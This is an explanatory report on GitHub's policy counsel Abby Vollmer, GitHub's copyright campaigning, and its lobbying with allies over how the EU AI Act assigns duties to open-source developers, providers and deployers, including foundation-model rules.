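# Abby Vollmer, GitHub and open-source developers in the EU AI Act

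## Who is Abby Vollmer, and what part did she play in GitHub's work on the AI Act?

Abby Vollmer is Director of Platform Policy and Counsel at GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store, share and jointly improve code. GitHub's position paper *EU AI Act* (2022) reports 83 million developers on the platform, more than 22 million of them in Europe. Much of what they publish there is open source, meaning its licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it. While the European Union was drafting its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, GitHub lobbied for the law's duties to fall on whoever brings an AI product into use, rather than on people who publish open-source code and models.

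Vollmer's known work on European law is about an earlier debate over copyright. From 2018 to 2021 she published posts on GitHub's blog about upload filters, takedowns and platform liability. No article, talk, interview or filing by her on the AI Act is known from 2022 to 2024, when GitHub was campaigning on it. The company's statements on the Act are either unsigned or come from three other people: Thomas Dohmke, then chief executive; Shelley McKinley, the chief legal officer; and Peter Cihon, a policy manager.

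### How the AI Act assigns duties

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents national governments, settled its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament voted for its own version on 14 June 2023. Negotiators from the three institutions then worked out a common text in talks known as trilogues, and reached political agreement in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules apply in stages, and *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) gives 2 August 2027 as the date of the last stage.

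The law sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. Limited-risk systems mostly face disclosure rules, so people who talk to a chatbot must be able to know that it is a machine. Everything else, such as a spam filter, is minimal-risk and faces almost no new rules. During the negotiations, legislators added separate rules for the large models that underlie many products. Parliament called these foundation models, but the final law uses the term general-purpose AI models.

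Most of the duties fall on the *provider*. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under their own name. A *deployer* is whoever uses a system professionally under their own authority (the 2021 draft called deployers "users"). Most duties begin when somebody first supplies the product in the EU or supplies a system for its first use.

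GitHub's case also rested on the distinction between an AI system and an AI component. A system is the working whole that takes inputs and produces outputs for a user. A component is a part used to build a system, such as code, a dataset or a trained model. Suppose a student trains a model that scores CVs and posts it on GitHub for free. A software firm then builds the model into a recruitment service, which it sells to employers. The firm is the provider of a high-risk system, and the employers are its deployers. The student made only a component and sold nothing. GitHub feared that loose drafting would make the student a provider too, merely for posting the model.

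### Vollmer's job

On GitHub's author page, Vollmer describes her work as "building and guiding implementation of GitHub's approach to content moderation". She also lists developing policy positions, giving legal support on content rules and their enforcement, and dealing with policymakers. A 2021 speaker biography from GitHub adds advocacy strategies and "mobilizing developers". Her title was Senior Policy Manager earlier, when ITWeb reported on the copyright dispute.

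Vollmer's brief was broad enough to include the AI Act, but that doesn't show that she worked on it. GitHub also had a separate Head of Developer Policy, Mike Linksvayer, who led the company's advocacy for developers worldwide, according to his OECD speaker biography. Vollmer's own role has to be judged from the work she signed, and most of her signed work on Europe concerns a single directive.

### Upload filters and the Copyright Directive

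The Commission proposed a new copyright directive in 2016. Its Article 13 would have required platforms to check all user uploads for possible infringement. It was aimed at music and video, where rightholders complained that streaming sites earned far more from their works than they passed on. But copyright also covers code, and the draft applied to code-sharing sites too.

Vollmer's first post on the proposal, GitHub's *EU wants to require platforms to filter uploaded content (including code)* (2018), opens with a mock-up in which a programmer tries to send a change to a project on GitHub and gets an error message saying that Article 13 filters have blocked the upload because it could infringe a copyright. She went on to explain that filters suit code badly because a program tends to have many authors and layers, and its parts often come under different licences, so an automatic check will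 often be wrong. Open-source licences make the problem worse. A song filter can treat a match with a known recording as a warning sign, but when two projects contain the same code, it often means only that the second team reused it as the licence allows.

One such error can also break other people's software. Most programs rely on packages that other people wrote, called dependencies, sometimes hundreds of them, which a programmer's tools fetch when building the program. If a filter wrongly removes one package, the projects that need it stop working. The programmers whose code is removed are themselves copyright holders, the people the directive was meant to protect.

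Vollmer asked developers to write to EU legislators and request an exclusion for "software repositories". Parliament and Council soon had an exclusion in their drafts, but it covered only non-profit platforms. Vollmer explained in *EU policymakers respond to developers on upload filters* (April 2018) that this was little help because GitHub and many sites like it are businesses.

On 12 September 2018 Parliament dropped the non-profit condition and voted to exclude "open source software developing platforms". In GitHub's *What’s next for the EU copyright proposal?* (2018), Vollmer wrote that the company had backed a broader exclusion that also covered archives and repositories, because much software development happens outside the platforms Parliament had named. The Council kept the non-profit condition. In October Vollmer spoke at an event in Brussels that GitHub held with the software company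 Red Hat and OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, and GitHub met the officials negotiating the text. She argued in GitHub's *EU copyright update* (2018) that a platform can run as a business without profiting from the open-source code on it. This is true of licence fees, which open-source authors do not charge, but it is less convincing as a description of GitHub's business, since free public projects help attract the programmers to whom the company sells other services.

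The negotiators accepted the point, and the text they agreed in February 2019 excluded "open source software developing and sharing platforms", with no non-profit condition. In its summary of the approved directive, the law firm Mishcon de Reya gave GitHub as its example of such a platform. Vollmer's own account, GitHub's *The EU Copyright Directive* (2019), credits the developers who wrote in. She was a participant describing a success, and other companies and groups were pressing the same case, so nobody can say how much GitHub, let alone Vollmer, contributed to the result.

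Policymakers told GitHub that they had not been thinking about software when they drafted the proposal. The exemption therefore corrected an oversight, and few people had a reason to oppose it. GitHub did not have this advantage in 2023, when Parliament's drafts of the AI Act deliberately applied the rules for foundation models to open-source ones.

Vollmer's signed work came closest to AI policy during the copyright campaign. Developers of AI models depend on text and data mining, which means copying large collections of material so that software can find patterns in them. Parliament's version of the directive let research institutions do this for non-profit science and left any wider permission to each member state. In October 2018 Vollmer asked for a wider exception that would bind every member state, and told developers to stress its importance for artificial intelligence and machine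 learning. The final text made the wider exception mandatory but let rightholders opt their works out. This debate concerned who may copy training data, whereas the AI Act, which the Commission proposed two and a half years after Vollmer's request, deals mainly with the duties of those who supply and use AI.

GitHub kept using the copyright result as a precedent. Writing for GitHub (2019) that April, Vollmer offered it as a lesson to the US Copyright Office, which was reviewing American rules on platform liability. In Brussels in February 2023, Dohmke cited the directive as an earlier case of the company fighting for European developers (GitHub, *Europe’s chance to be a leader in the age of AI*, 2023). That summer GitHub and five other organisations signed a joint paper on the AI Act, reproduced in EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. Part of the paper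 covers how other EU laws had accommodated open source. But the copyright precedent fits the AI Act only loosely, because it protects a host from liability for what its users upload, while GitHub's main request on the AI Act was protection for the uploaders.

### Takedowns and safe harbours

Vollmer's later posts are mostly about American law and GitHub's own rules. The best known concerns youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos. GitHub removed it in 2020 after a complaint under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US copyright law. Section 1201 of that law bans tools that bypass the technical locks on copyrighted works, even when the person using the tool infringes no copyright. Vollmer's *Standing up for developers* (2020) announced that GitHub had restored the program. New information showed that it bypassed no such lock, and its maintainer had changed some tests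 that referred to copyrighted videos. Vollmer also promised that, from then on, technical and legal experts would examine each credible Section 1201 claim before GitHub removed anything, and that code would stay up in unclear cases. GitHub would also put $1 million into a legal defence fund for developers.

A month earlier, in GitHub's *Safe harbors for software collaboration, part 1* (2020), she had explained safe harbours, the rules that protect platforms from liability for what their users post. Under the DMCA's version, a platform keeps this protection if it promptly removes infringing material after a valid notice. A single infringement claim can bring damages of up to $150,000, so a host with millions of users, such as GitHub, could hardly operate without that protection. In part two, published in April 2021, Vollmer warned that new rules written for social media could weaken safe harbours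 for code platforms, where harmful content is less of a problem.

This argument resembles GitHub's later one on AI. Both leave little of the burden on the host, but they place responsibility on different parties. A safe harbour leaves the person who posts unlawful material responsible for it, while GitHub's proposal for the AI Act would largely free the person who posts a model from duties and place them on the firm that builds a product from it.

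Her last known signed post for GitHub, published in November 2021, describes the company's approach to moderation. She wrote that GitHub is "often included in regulations meant for other companies", with unintended consequences for developers. GitHub made the same complaint in its AI Act campaign, but it had been saying much the same since 2018, so the similarity doesn't show that she drafted any of the campaign material. Soon after the post, she sat on a panel on human rights and content moderation at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting. According to the report on GitHub's blog, she said that the company uses human rights as the baseline for its rules and applies the least restrictive measure it can. The report doesn't mention any comments from her about AI.

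### Who spoke for GitHub on the AI Act

The campaign's first substantial document was the position paper of 20 October 2022, which reached policymakers some weeks before the Council settled its position. It names no author. In a speech at the EU Open Source Policy Summit in Brussels on 3 February 2023, Dohmke asked for open-source developers to be exempt. He told the audience he had never given remarks on public policy before. In April, as a vote in Parliament approached, GitHub and seven other organisations wrote to four of its members. The letter, Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption* (2023), carries the organisations' names but no individual's.

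Two more GitHub employees spoke publicly about the Act in July 2023, after Parliament's vote. McKinley (2023) made GitHub's case under her own name in *Fortune*, in *The EU A.I. Act can get democratic control of artificial intelligence*. Cihon, then a senior policy manager, presented the joint paper to the press, telling Tech Brew (2023) that it offered recommendations to improve the existing draft. He also wrote the blog post that launched the paper, GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source*. The post is listed on his author page, which begins with GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI*. McKinley was still speaking for GitHub on the subject in September 2024, when Tech Brew (2024) interviewed her about the EU law and a Californian AI safety bill.

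Vollmer does not appear in any of this. An archived copy of GitHub's policy page from June 2023 shows recent posts by Linksvayer, McKinley and two others, but none by her. Plushcap, a site that indexes company blogs, lists many of her posts from 2018 to 2021 and none after that. However, it lists so few GitHub posts from 2022 to 2024 that this is weak evidence that she stopped posting.

Cihon's launch post is the closest thing to an official history of the campaign. He wrote that GitHub had represented the open-source community in the EU's deliberations since the Act's introduction in 2021. The only colleagues he named were Dohmke and McKinley, and he left himself out too, although he was plainly doing some of the work. Policy staff often draft what executives deliver, and the 2022 paper is unsigned. Vollmer, Linksvayer, Cihon or an outside adviser may have helped write it, but nothing on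 the public record favours any one of them.

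## Why did GitHub want duties to fall on those who bring AI into use?

GitHub gave two main reasons. The technical reason was that code and trained models affect nobody until someone builds them into a working system. The position paper of October 2022 makes this argument and proposes amendments based on it. The other reason, which Dohmke gave in his Brussels speech, was that many of the people who publish code and models are volunteers who could not do the paperwork for a regulated product.

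GitHub objected to rules that the Council of the EU had added to the draft AI Act. In *How will the AI Act deal with open source AI systems*, the think tank Open Future explains that the Commission's 2021 proposal regulated high-risk uses of AI, not the mere availability of a model. In May 2022, a draft from the Council of the EU (2022) added rules for "general purpose AI systems", which perform widely useful functions such as translation or image recognition. The rules would apply even to a pre-trained model that its user still had to adapt. GitHub wrote its amendments to a later version, the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022), which expressly included open-source releases in its definition of these systems.

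### Six layers of software

GitHub divided the software behind an AI product into six layers, which it called the AI software stack. A firm building a tool to score job applicants' CVs, for example, uses infrastructure software, such as Kubernetes, to spread the heavy computation of training across many processors. It chooses an algorithm and writes code to specify it. Training and evaluation packages run the training and test the results; one of GitHub's examples, Fairlearn, helps developers check for bias. Training produces the AI model, a file that can turn the text of a CV into a score. Serving software runs the model and feeds it data, and an interface lets a recruiter use it.

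GitHub argued that, on its own, the code in each layer fell outside the Act, and that a model by itself is not enough to put an AI system into service. The Council's draft conflicted with this reading because it referred to general-purpose systems supplied "as a pre-trained model". GitHub's amendments would have removed the conflict.

The distinction is convincing for a tool like Kubernetes, which also runs plenty of software unrelated to AI. It is less convincing for the trained model, because a CV tool gets much of its accuracy and bias from the model, and the layers around it may need only a few lines of standard code. GitHub acknowledged in a footnote that the same person may write or run several layers. Someone who posts a model with a script to run it and a web page for entering CVs has published nearly the whole system.

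### What GitHub wanted to change

Two of the amendments were to recitals, the numbered paragraphs that come before a law's binding articles and help courts interpret them. GitHub wanted Recital 6 to state that code and models "incapable of producing outputs directly" are not AI systems, which would have put the stack argument into the law.

Recital 60 of the Commission's proposal said that suppliers of software, pre-trained models and data should cooperate with providers "as appropriate". GitHub read this as confirming that such suppliers were not putting an AI system on the market, though the recital doesn't say so directly. GitHub's version of the recital limited the cooperation to those who sell software or supply it commercially, and made it "proportionate to risk".

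Article 2(7) of the Council's draft exempted research and development, and GitHub wanted the exemption to include "the sharing of free and open source software code and AI models". This was a large addition because it would treat publication as part of research even when the publisher expects companies to build on the result. The Council explained the exemption more narrowly in Recital 12b, where the usual duties applied to any system that research brought to the market or into service.

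GitHub also asked the Council to delete Article 4a(2), which applied the general-purpose rules to pre-trained models even if the user would fine-tune them. Fine-tuning means training a model further, often to suit it to one task. GitHub argued that fine-tuning is still part of development, so a person who posts a model for others to fine-tune has not yet supplied a system. It feared that the clause would cover researchers who share a model without intending to become commercial suppliers.

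Finally, GitHub wanted the reference to open-source software removed from Article 3(1b), the definition of a general-purpose AI system. That deletion would not have exempted open models, since they could still meet the rest of the definition. For an exemption, GitHub turned to the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022), which the German member Axel Voss had steered through the committee. Under its text, the Act would not apply to open-source AI systems until somebody put them into service or supplied them for payment, including payment for technical support.

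In its edits to this text, GitHub added wording to make clear that high-risk systems would be covered even when nobody pays for them, because it did not want to give companies an incentive to escape the law by choosing an open licence. But it wanted developers of open-source AI to be under no duty to work with a firm that builds a high-risk product from their work. The committee's version obliged the original provider to hand over, on request, the information that the new provider needed to comply.

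GitHub cited two other Commission proposals from 2022 as precedents, one on cybersecurity and one on liability for defective products. Both excluded open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. GitHub's proposal for the AI Act was stricter in one respect, since it kept free high-risk systems within the Act's scope.

### Volunteers and "entities shipping products"

In the speech text GitHub published, Dohmke described open source as a community of people, not of entities. He said contributors are often volunteers, many with two jobs, who usually don't profit from their work or have "big budgets and compliance departments". He therefore argued that the burden should fall on "entities shipping products". A company can pay for testing and documentation from product revenue, but a volunteer facing the same costs may stop publishing.

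Dohmke gave no figures on how many contributors to open-source AI are volunteers, and his main example, Stable Diffusion, fits the argument poorly. Researchers in Munich released the image generator in August 2022. He said they had support from two companies, a German non-profit and an open-source collaborative, and that the original training cost more than €500,000. Other developers then improved the model until it could run on a smartphone. His description may suit many of those later contributors, but a project with half a million euros for training could probably have afforded some documentation.

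His call to exempt open-source developers also went further than the position paper, which would have kept some of them under the Act. In a July 2023 post for GitHub, Cihon called the proposal a "tailored exemption", which describes the amendments better.

### Who would owe what for a hiring tool

GitHub wanted the provider's duties to pass from the open-source contributor to whoever puts a system into service. In the final Act's terms, that person is often the provider of the system. The proposal can sound like a plan to put the duties on deployers, because in everyday speech anyone who brings an AI product into use "deploys" it. The final Act uses the word more narrowly, for those who use a system professionally. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, describes the Act's chain of responsibility as running from the providers of general-purpose models, through the providers of AI systems, to deployers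 and other operators (CERRE, 2025).

Under GitHub's proposed text, the student who posted a CV-scoring model would have no duties. The model alone would not be an AI system, sharing it would count as research and development, and the student would not have to answer questions from firms that use it.

The software firm that sells a hiring product built on the model would have far more duties, because it would be the provider of a high-risk system. Under the Council of the EU's September 2022 draft, the firm would have to identify the risks to applicants and manage them for as long as the product is in use. Its training and testing data would have to be relevant and representative of the people the product will assess. The firm would also have to write technical documentation and instructions, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the product is accurate and secure. Before selling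 the product, it would need a conformity assessment, a formal check that the product meets these requirements. It would have to keep monitoring the product after the sale.

The employer who buys the product has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, monitor how the system performs and keep records. But if the employer instead builds its own tool from the student's model and puts it into service under its own name, it takes on the provider's duties as well.

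If the student sets up a free website where anyone can upload CVs and receive scores, the student has put a high-risk system into service and would have the same duties as the software firm, even without a compliance department. GitHub accepted this result. Its note on the amendment says that high-risk uses are covered whether or not the activity is commercial. Under GitHub's text, duties depended on what a person did with the model, so Dohmke's point about volunteers' limited means would not have helped the student.

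In the hardest case, which lies between the two, the student posts a complete CV-scoring program but does not operate it for anyone. This program produces outputs, so GitHub's sentence in Recital 6 would not protect it. Whether the Act applied would probably depend on whether the student had made the program "available on the market", which in the Council's draft meant supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A student working alone would probably stay outside the Act, but a start-up that gave away the same program to attract customers might be covered.

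### Can the firm fix the student's mistakes?

Five days after GitHub's paper, ten civil society groups, including Access Now and the Future of Life Institute, argued the opposite to members of Parliament. In *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022), they argued that a fault in a general-purpose system reappears in every product that others build on it. Firms downstream generally can't change how the model behaves, and they don't know what design choices went into it. The groups therefore wanted the original developers to meet the main requirements before release, regardless of how they made their systems available. Those downstream would keep the duties specific to a high-risk use, such as human oversight.

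This argument was about general-purpose AI and was not a reply to GitHub. It assumed that only "a handful" of very well-resourced developers make such systems, and the student with the CV model is not one of them. Open release also gives firms that use a model more control over it. A firm that downloads an open model can test it, retrain it or replace parts of it, while a firm that rents access over the internet can alter the model only as far as the seller allows.

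Even with the file, the firm doesn't know how the student made it. If the student trained the model on past hiring decisions that favoured men, the firm may find the bias by testing, but it can't document data it has never seen. Mozilla's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a company uses another firm's commercial model to summarise job applicants' writing samples. The company has no access to the training data, so it can't fully meet the EU Act's requirements on data and documentation. The model's supplier doesn't know exactly how the company will use the model, so it can't test properly for that use. Mozilla concluded that the two should share the duties.

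Mozilla, which also makes open-source software, proposed exempting the publisher of an open model if the model was not a commercial service and "the information necessary for compliance" was available to those downstream. Open Future preferred this to the legal affairs committee's text, which it thought failed to balance protecting open development with overseeing high-risk uses. It argued that developers would mostly be publishing information they already had. In the hiring example, the student would have to describe the training data and the tests, but would not have to assess every product someone might build from the model.

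Mozilla's condition deals with the objection better than GitHub's amendments, which contained no such condition. GitHub had a fair concern about a duty to collaborate, because a developer whose free model became popular could get requests from hundreds of firms. But publishing the information once, with the model, would avoid most of that work.

GitHub argued that liability law would encourage contributors to document their work without a legal duty to do so. In September 2022 the Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. A rejected applicant who sues over a biased hiring tool, for example, would normally have to prove that the firm's fault caused the tool's output, which is hard to do from outside the firm. Under the proposal, a court could presume that link in certain conditions. GitHub expected firms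 facing this risk to choose well-documented code and models, which would give contributors a reason to provide documentation. It called the proposal "adequate" for general-purpose models and components.

Even as proposed, that incentive was indirect, because it depended on injured people bringing claims and on firms having a well-documented model to choose. The directive, which GitHub had offered as a sufficient answer, never became law. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025), which gives discrimination in recruitment as an example of what the law would have covered, reported in February 2025 that the Commission was dropping it for lack of agreement. The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025) made the decision official on 6 October. Victims still have other legal routes, and Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* notes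 that the EU had meanwhile been revising its product liability rules to include software.

GitHub has continued to resist making contributors answer for how others use their work. In June 2026 it joined Mozilla and two AI companies in opposing part of a Californian bill that would require developers to revoke a licence when a user breaks certain rules. Open-source licences are designed to be irrevocable so that others can safely build on the work. This supports GitHub's point about control, since an author who has released a model generally can't take it back from a firm that misuses it. It is also a reason to ask for good documentation when a model is released.

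### GitHub's own stake

One of the five recommendations in the 2022 paper was meant to protect GitHub itself. The Council's draft defined a distributor as anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI system available on the EU market. This included free supply, as long as it was part of a commercial activity. GitHub is a business that hosts other people's models, so it might have counted as a distributor and might have had to vet uploads, the sort of duty it had fought in the copyright debate. GitHub asked for clarification that code-sharing platforms are not distributors, and compared them to logistics companies that carry parts between businesses.

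The comparison has a weakness, although no critic is known to have challenged GitHub on this request. Dohmke told his Brussels audience that people could start up Stable Diffusion "in seconds right on GitHub", and a platform that helps people run a model does more than host it. The request was still reasonable for ordinary hosting, because GitHub can't know what each of its millions of users will do with an upload.

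Microsoft's ownership of GitHub raises a broader doubt about GitHub's motives. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, accuses large technology companies in *Byte by byte* (2023) of trying to avoid compliance by assigning it to "downstream deployers". The group's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) says AI is increasingly central to the business of companies including Microsoft. The group made its accusation against Big Tech, so applying it to GitHub is an inference from Microsoft's ownership and what GitHub asked for.

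The requests did overlap. Three weeks before GitHub's paper, BSA (2022), a software trade group, led ten industry associations in urging the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act altogether. GitHub did not go that far. Microsoft founded BSA in 1988, according to Neowin's *Microsoft-backed BSA calls for federal rules and guidelines on AI*, but there is no known evidence that Microsoft directed GitHub's position. Still, GitHub could have protected volunteers with narrower wording, and two of its amendments were not limited to open source. The new sentence in Recital 6 and the deletion of Article 4a(2) would also have helped a large company that licensed a closed pre-trained model to other businesses.

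GitHub also sells its own AI product, the coding assistant Copilot. Dohmke promoted it in the same speech, saying it let developers write code in half the time. The investment firm Sequoia Capital's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot* credits it with more than 40 percent of GitHub's revenue growth. Some programmers have disputed Copilot's use of open-source code, which gives them a reason to doubt that GitHub speaks for them. However, that dispute has little bearing on who should answer for a hiring tool. GitHub's principle would not have excused Copilot, because GitHub sells it as a finished product under its own name and so would be its provider.

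## What did GitHub and its allies want changed in Parliament's rules for foundation models?

In April 2023 GitHub and seven other organisations asked the European Parliament to delete one sentence from its draft of the AI Act. The sentence excluded general-purpose models, such as large language models, from the draft's open-source exemption. Parliament kept the rule. By July most of the group accepted some duties for these models, but wanted the heavier ones to apply only to models in commercial or large-scale use.

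### The April letter

The letter went to Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the Act, and to two other members, Sergey Lagodinsky and Axel Voss. Three of the signatories work directly on AI models. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that trains and publishes language models. LAION, a non-profit founded in Hamburg, publishes large datasets of captioned images. Hugging Face is a company whose website hosts models and datasets much as GitHub hosts code. OpenForum Europe, Open Future, Creative Commons and Wikimedia also signed.

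Open Future's published copy of the letter includes the 23 March draft that the signatories criticised. The draft exempted open-source AI components, but the signatories identified three limits on the exemption. The Act would still cover open-source systems in commercial use. It would also cover any system in service, even a free one, that was high-risk, banned or subject to disclosure rules, and it would cover every open-source general-purpose model. The signatories called much of this "well-reasoned" and objected only to the limit on general-purpose models. They agreed that general-purpose AI needed scrutiny, but thought the other two limits already provided for it.

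Their main example was a research project by EleutherAI. The draft required developers to register each general-purpose model in an EU database. According to the letter, EleutherAI had released 154 models for each of 16 model designs, so the project would have needed 2,464 registrations.

That figure depends on what counts as a model. The later joint paper, published by EleutherAI and five other organisations, describes the project, Pythia, as 16 language models with 154 checkpoints each. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved partway through training, which researchers compare to study, for example, how models come to repeat passages from their training data. A regulator might well have accepted one entry for each of the 16 models, or one for the whole set. The example shows that the drafters had finished products in mind, but a sentence allowing joint registration would have solved this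 particular problem.

### What Parliament adopted

Two parliamentary committees approved a revised text on 11 May, and the full Parliament followed on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its legislative record. The text, later published in the EU's Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), gave GitHub much of what it had wanted since its October 2022 paper, but not what it wanted for foundation models.

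Three new recitals protected open-source components. Recital 12a said the Act should not apply to them unless a provider supplied them as part of a high-risk or banned system, or one with disclosure duties. Under Recital 12b, developing a component collaboratively or posting it on an open repository did not count as placing it on the market or putting it into service. But charging for the component or for technical support could count as commercial activity, as could running a platform that earns money from other services. Recital 12c said contributors should not have to help the firms that build on their work. It encouraged contributors to publish model cards, short documents that describe what a model does, how its developers made it and where it fails.

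Article 2(5e) put the exemption into the binding part of the law but provided that it "shall not apply to foundation models". Parliament defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The joint paper estimated that several hundred openly available models met this definition. EleutherAI would lose the exemption for its language models, while a student who posts a model that only scores CVs would keep it.

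Article 28b imposed duties on providers of foundation models, including models under open-source licences. Contributors also lost some protection between March and June. The March draft of Article 28 freed them from any duty to assist firms downstream. The adopted article drops that exemption and requires the provider of a foundation model to give documentation and other help to a firm that builds the model directly into a high-risk system.

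These provisions were hard to reconcile. The duties in Article 28b began when a provider made a model available on the market or put it into service, but under Recital 12b, posting a model on a repository was neither. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) concluded that it was unclear whether a group that only posted a foundation model had to comply. Article 28b could be read as covering open models only when somebody supplied them commercially, but a cautious contributor could not rely on that reading because a recital cannot overrule an article. Stability AI, a company that backed the image generator Stable Diffusion, also noted in *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* that the recitals implied protection for open models that the binding text did not contain.

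### From an exemption to lighter duties

Open Future had signed the April letter, but in its May analysis it wrote that the rules for foundation models should also cover open-source ones. It suggested basic duties for all foundation models and further duties for those used widely or commercially.

GitHub's chief legal officer, McKinley, made a similar argument in *Fortune* on 17 July. She praised Parliament's exemption and said the final law should keep it, but she did not ask for it to cover foundation models. She wrote that it was unclear how open-source developers, academics and non-profits could meet "obligations tailored for products", and asked for requirements that matched each model's risk and that developers could carry out.

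The joint paper followed nine days later. All the April signatories except OpenForum Europe and Wikimedia signed it. Paul Keller of Open Future wrote in his announcement that the paper "explicitly does not propose a full-fledged exemption" for open-source foundation models.

It made five recommendations:

1. Define "AI component", a term Parliament had used without explaining it.
2. State clearly that developing open-source components together and posting them publicly does not bring the Act's duties on developers.
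3. Set up the AI Office that Parliament had proposed, and involve open-source developers in its work.
4. Let researchers do limited testing in real-world conditions.
5. Make the duties for foundation models proportionate.

The request on testing concerned Article 2(5d), which exempted research but not tests in real-world conditions. The signatories feared that this would stop researchers from putting demos of their models online, where people without technical skills can try them and find faults. They acknowledged that Parliament wanted to close a loophole. According to Open Future, civil society groups had worried that companies would call something a pilot project and use it on real people without the law's safeguards. The signatories asked for "limited" testing but did not specify the limit.

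### The objections to Article 28b

The paper's main objection was to the quality management system, a set of procedures for ensuring that an organisation follows the rules and can prove it. The signatories argued that such a system usually needs a final product to set the standard, and staff who know both the law and the technology. Volunteer projects typically have neither. The paper does not mention that Parliament had allowed providers to "experiment" with how they met this duty, though somebody would still have had to run the system. In *Deciphering Open Source in the EU AI Act*, Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), who worked at Hugging Face, agreed that the system could be expensive, especially for research labs and small firms, but called documenting models and datasets "much needed".

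The objection to independent experts was weaker. Article 28b required providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks by appropriate methods, "such as with the involvement of independent experts". The signatories warned that authorities might read this as a duty to hire outside specialists, which would be costly and, for many models, unnecessary. They added that outsiders can already examine open models more easily than closed ones. But "such as" suggests that hiring experts was only one option. The signatories also accepted the clause for all models without proposing to reword it.

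Parliament's rules required providers to design their models so that their energy use could be measured and logged. Open projects often train on other people's computers. BigScience, for example, a project of more than 1,200 researchers, trained its language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. The paper argued that only the owner of the machines can measure their consumption accurately. Developers could ask for the figures but might not be able to insist on getting them.

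Article 28b also required providers to keep technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years. The paper asked who would do this in a loose collaboration with no formal organisation. EleutherAI was a volunteer group for nearly three years before it became a legal entity. A site like GitHub can host the files, but it is harder to find someone who will still answer an authority's questions a decade later.

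The paper's overall complaint was that Parliament's approach required "full control of the development chain". Tech Brew's *Open-source stakeholders want EU AI Act edit access* presents this as a specific provision, which GitHub's Peter Cihon called "controversial". The phrase is actually the signatories' description of what the clauses of Article 28b would mean in practice, and Article 28b contains no such provision.

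### Two tiers of duties

The signatories sorted the duties in Article 28b into two groups. The basic duties would apply to every foundation model put into service or made available on the market. The rest would apply only to models made available on the market, which in EU law means supplied commercially, or to models in service that exceeded some threshold.

| Duty in Article 28b | Where the joint paper would apply it |
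|---|---|
| Identify and reduce foreseeable risks | Both tiers |
| Check training data for suitability and bias | Both tiers |
| Write documentation and instructions for firms downstream | Both tiers |
| For generative models: disclose that users are dealing with AI, guard against illegal output, summarise copyrighted training data | Both tiers |
| Test for performance, safety and cybersecurity | Upper tier only |
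| Reduce and log energy use | Upper tier only |
| Run a quality management system | Upper tier only |
| Register in the EU database | Upper tier only |
| Keep documentation for ten years | Upper tier only |

The duties in both tiers were substantial. Under GitHub's 2022 amendments, someone who posted a pre-trained model would not even have had to document it for the firms that used it. In the joint paper, GitHub and its allies accepted duties to document models, check data and assess risks. They left the threshold to the AI Office and did not say what the office should measure (the final Act uses computing power).

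However, the second recommendation could have undone much of this concession. Under it, the EU would confirm that posting components on a public repository is neither placing them on the market nor putting them into service. The paper treats models as components, and even its basic duties applied only to models on the market or in service. If legislators had adopted both recommendations as written, a group that posted a foundation model for free and did nothing else with it could have argued that it had no duties. That would have suited EleutherAI's research models, but a large company could have used the same argument for a far more powerful model, because the threshold also applied only to models in service.

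### The case against special treatment

Some critics wanted duties on the original developer because they believed others could not repair the damage later. In April 2023, the month of the coalition's letter, the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, published the brief *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*. In it, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) pointed out that models can produce hate speech and repeat private information such as phone numbers and medical documents. They argued that only changes to the model itself could address these harms. They also opposed a clause in the Council's draft that excused developers who ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions, because they thought it would let large companies escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer.

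The brief was mainly about large companies, and Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) observed that it did not discuss open source separately. Irene Solaiman, policy director at Hugging Face, co-wrote the brief, according to Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, and Hugging Face signed the coalition's letter the same month. The brief is compatible with the coalition's position in July, which accepted some duties for open-source developers, but is harder to reconcile with its April request for an exemption. The brief's point about disclaimers also applies to open source, because open-source licences usually disclaim liability for how people use the work.

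The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wanted stricter rules than Parliament did. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, proposed that the law cover general-purpose systems "including as open-source software" and that outside bodies assess them. Providers would also have to check their customers' identities, monitor their use of the system, and restrict or withdraw access if they found a risk. Unlike a company that sells access over the internet, a group that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot do this, so the proposal would in practice have prevented the open release of general-purpose models. Brakel and Uuk expected the checks to be manageable because large providers would have only a limited number of customers to check. This suggests that they were thinking of commercial services, even though their definition covered much more.

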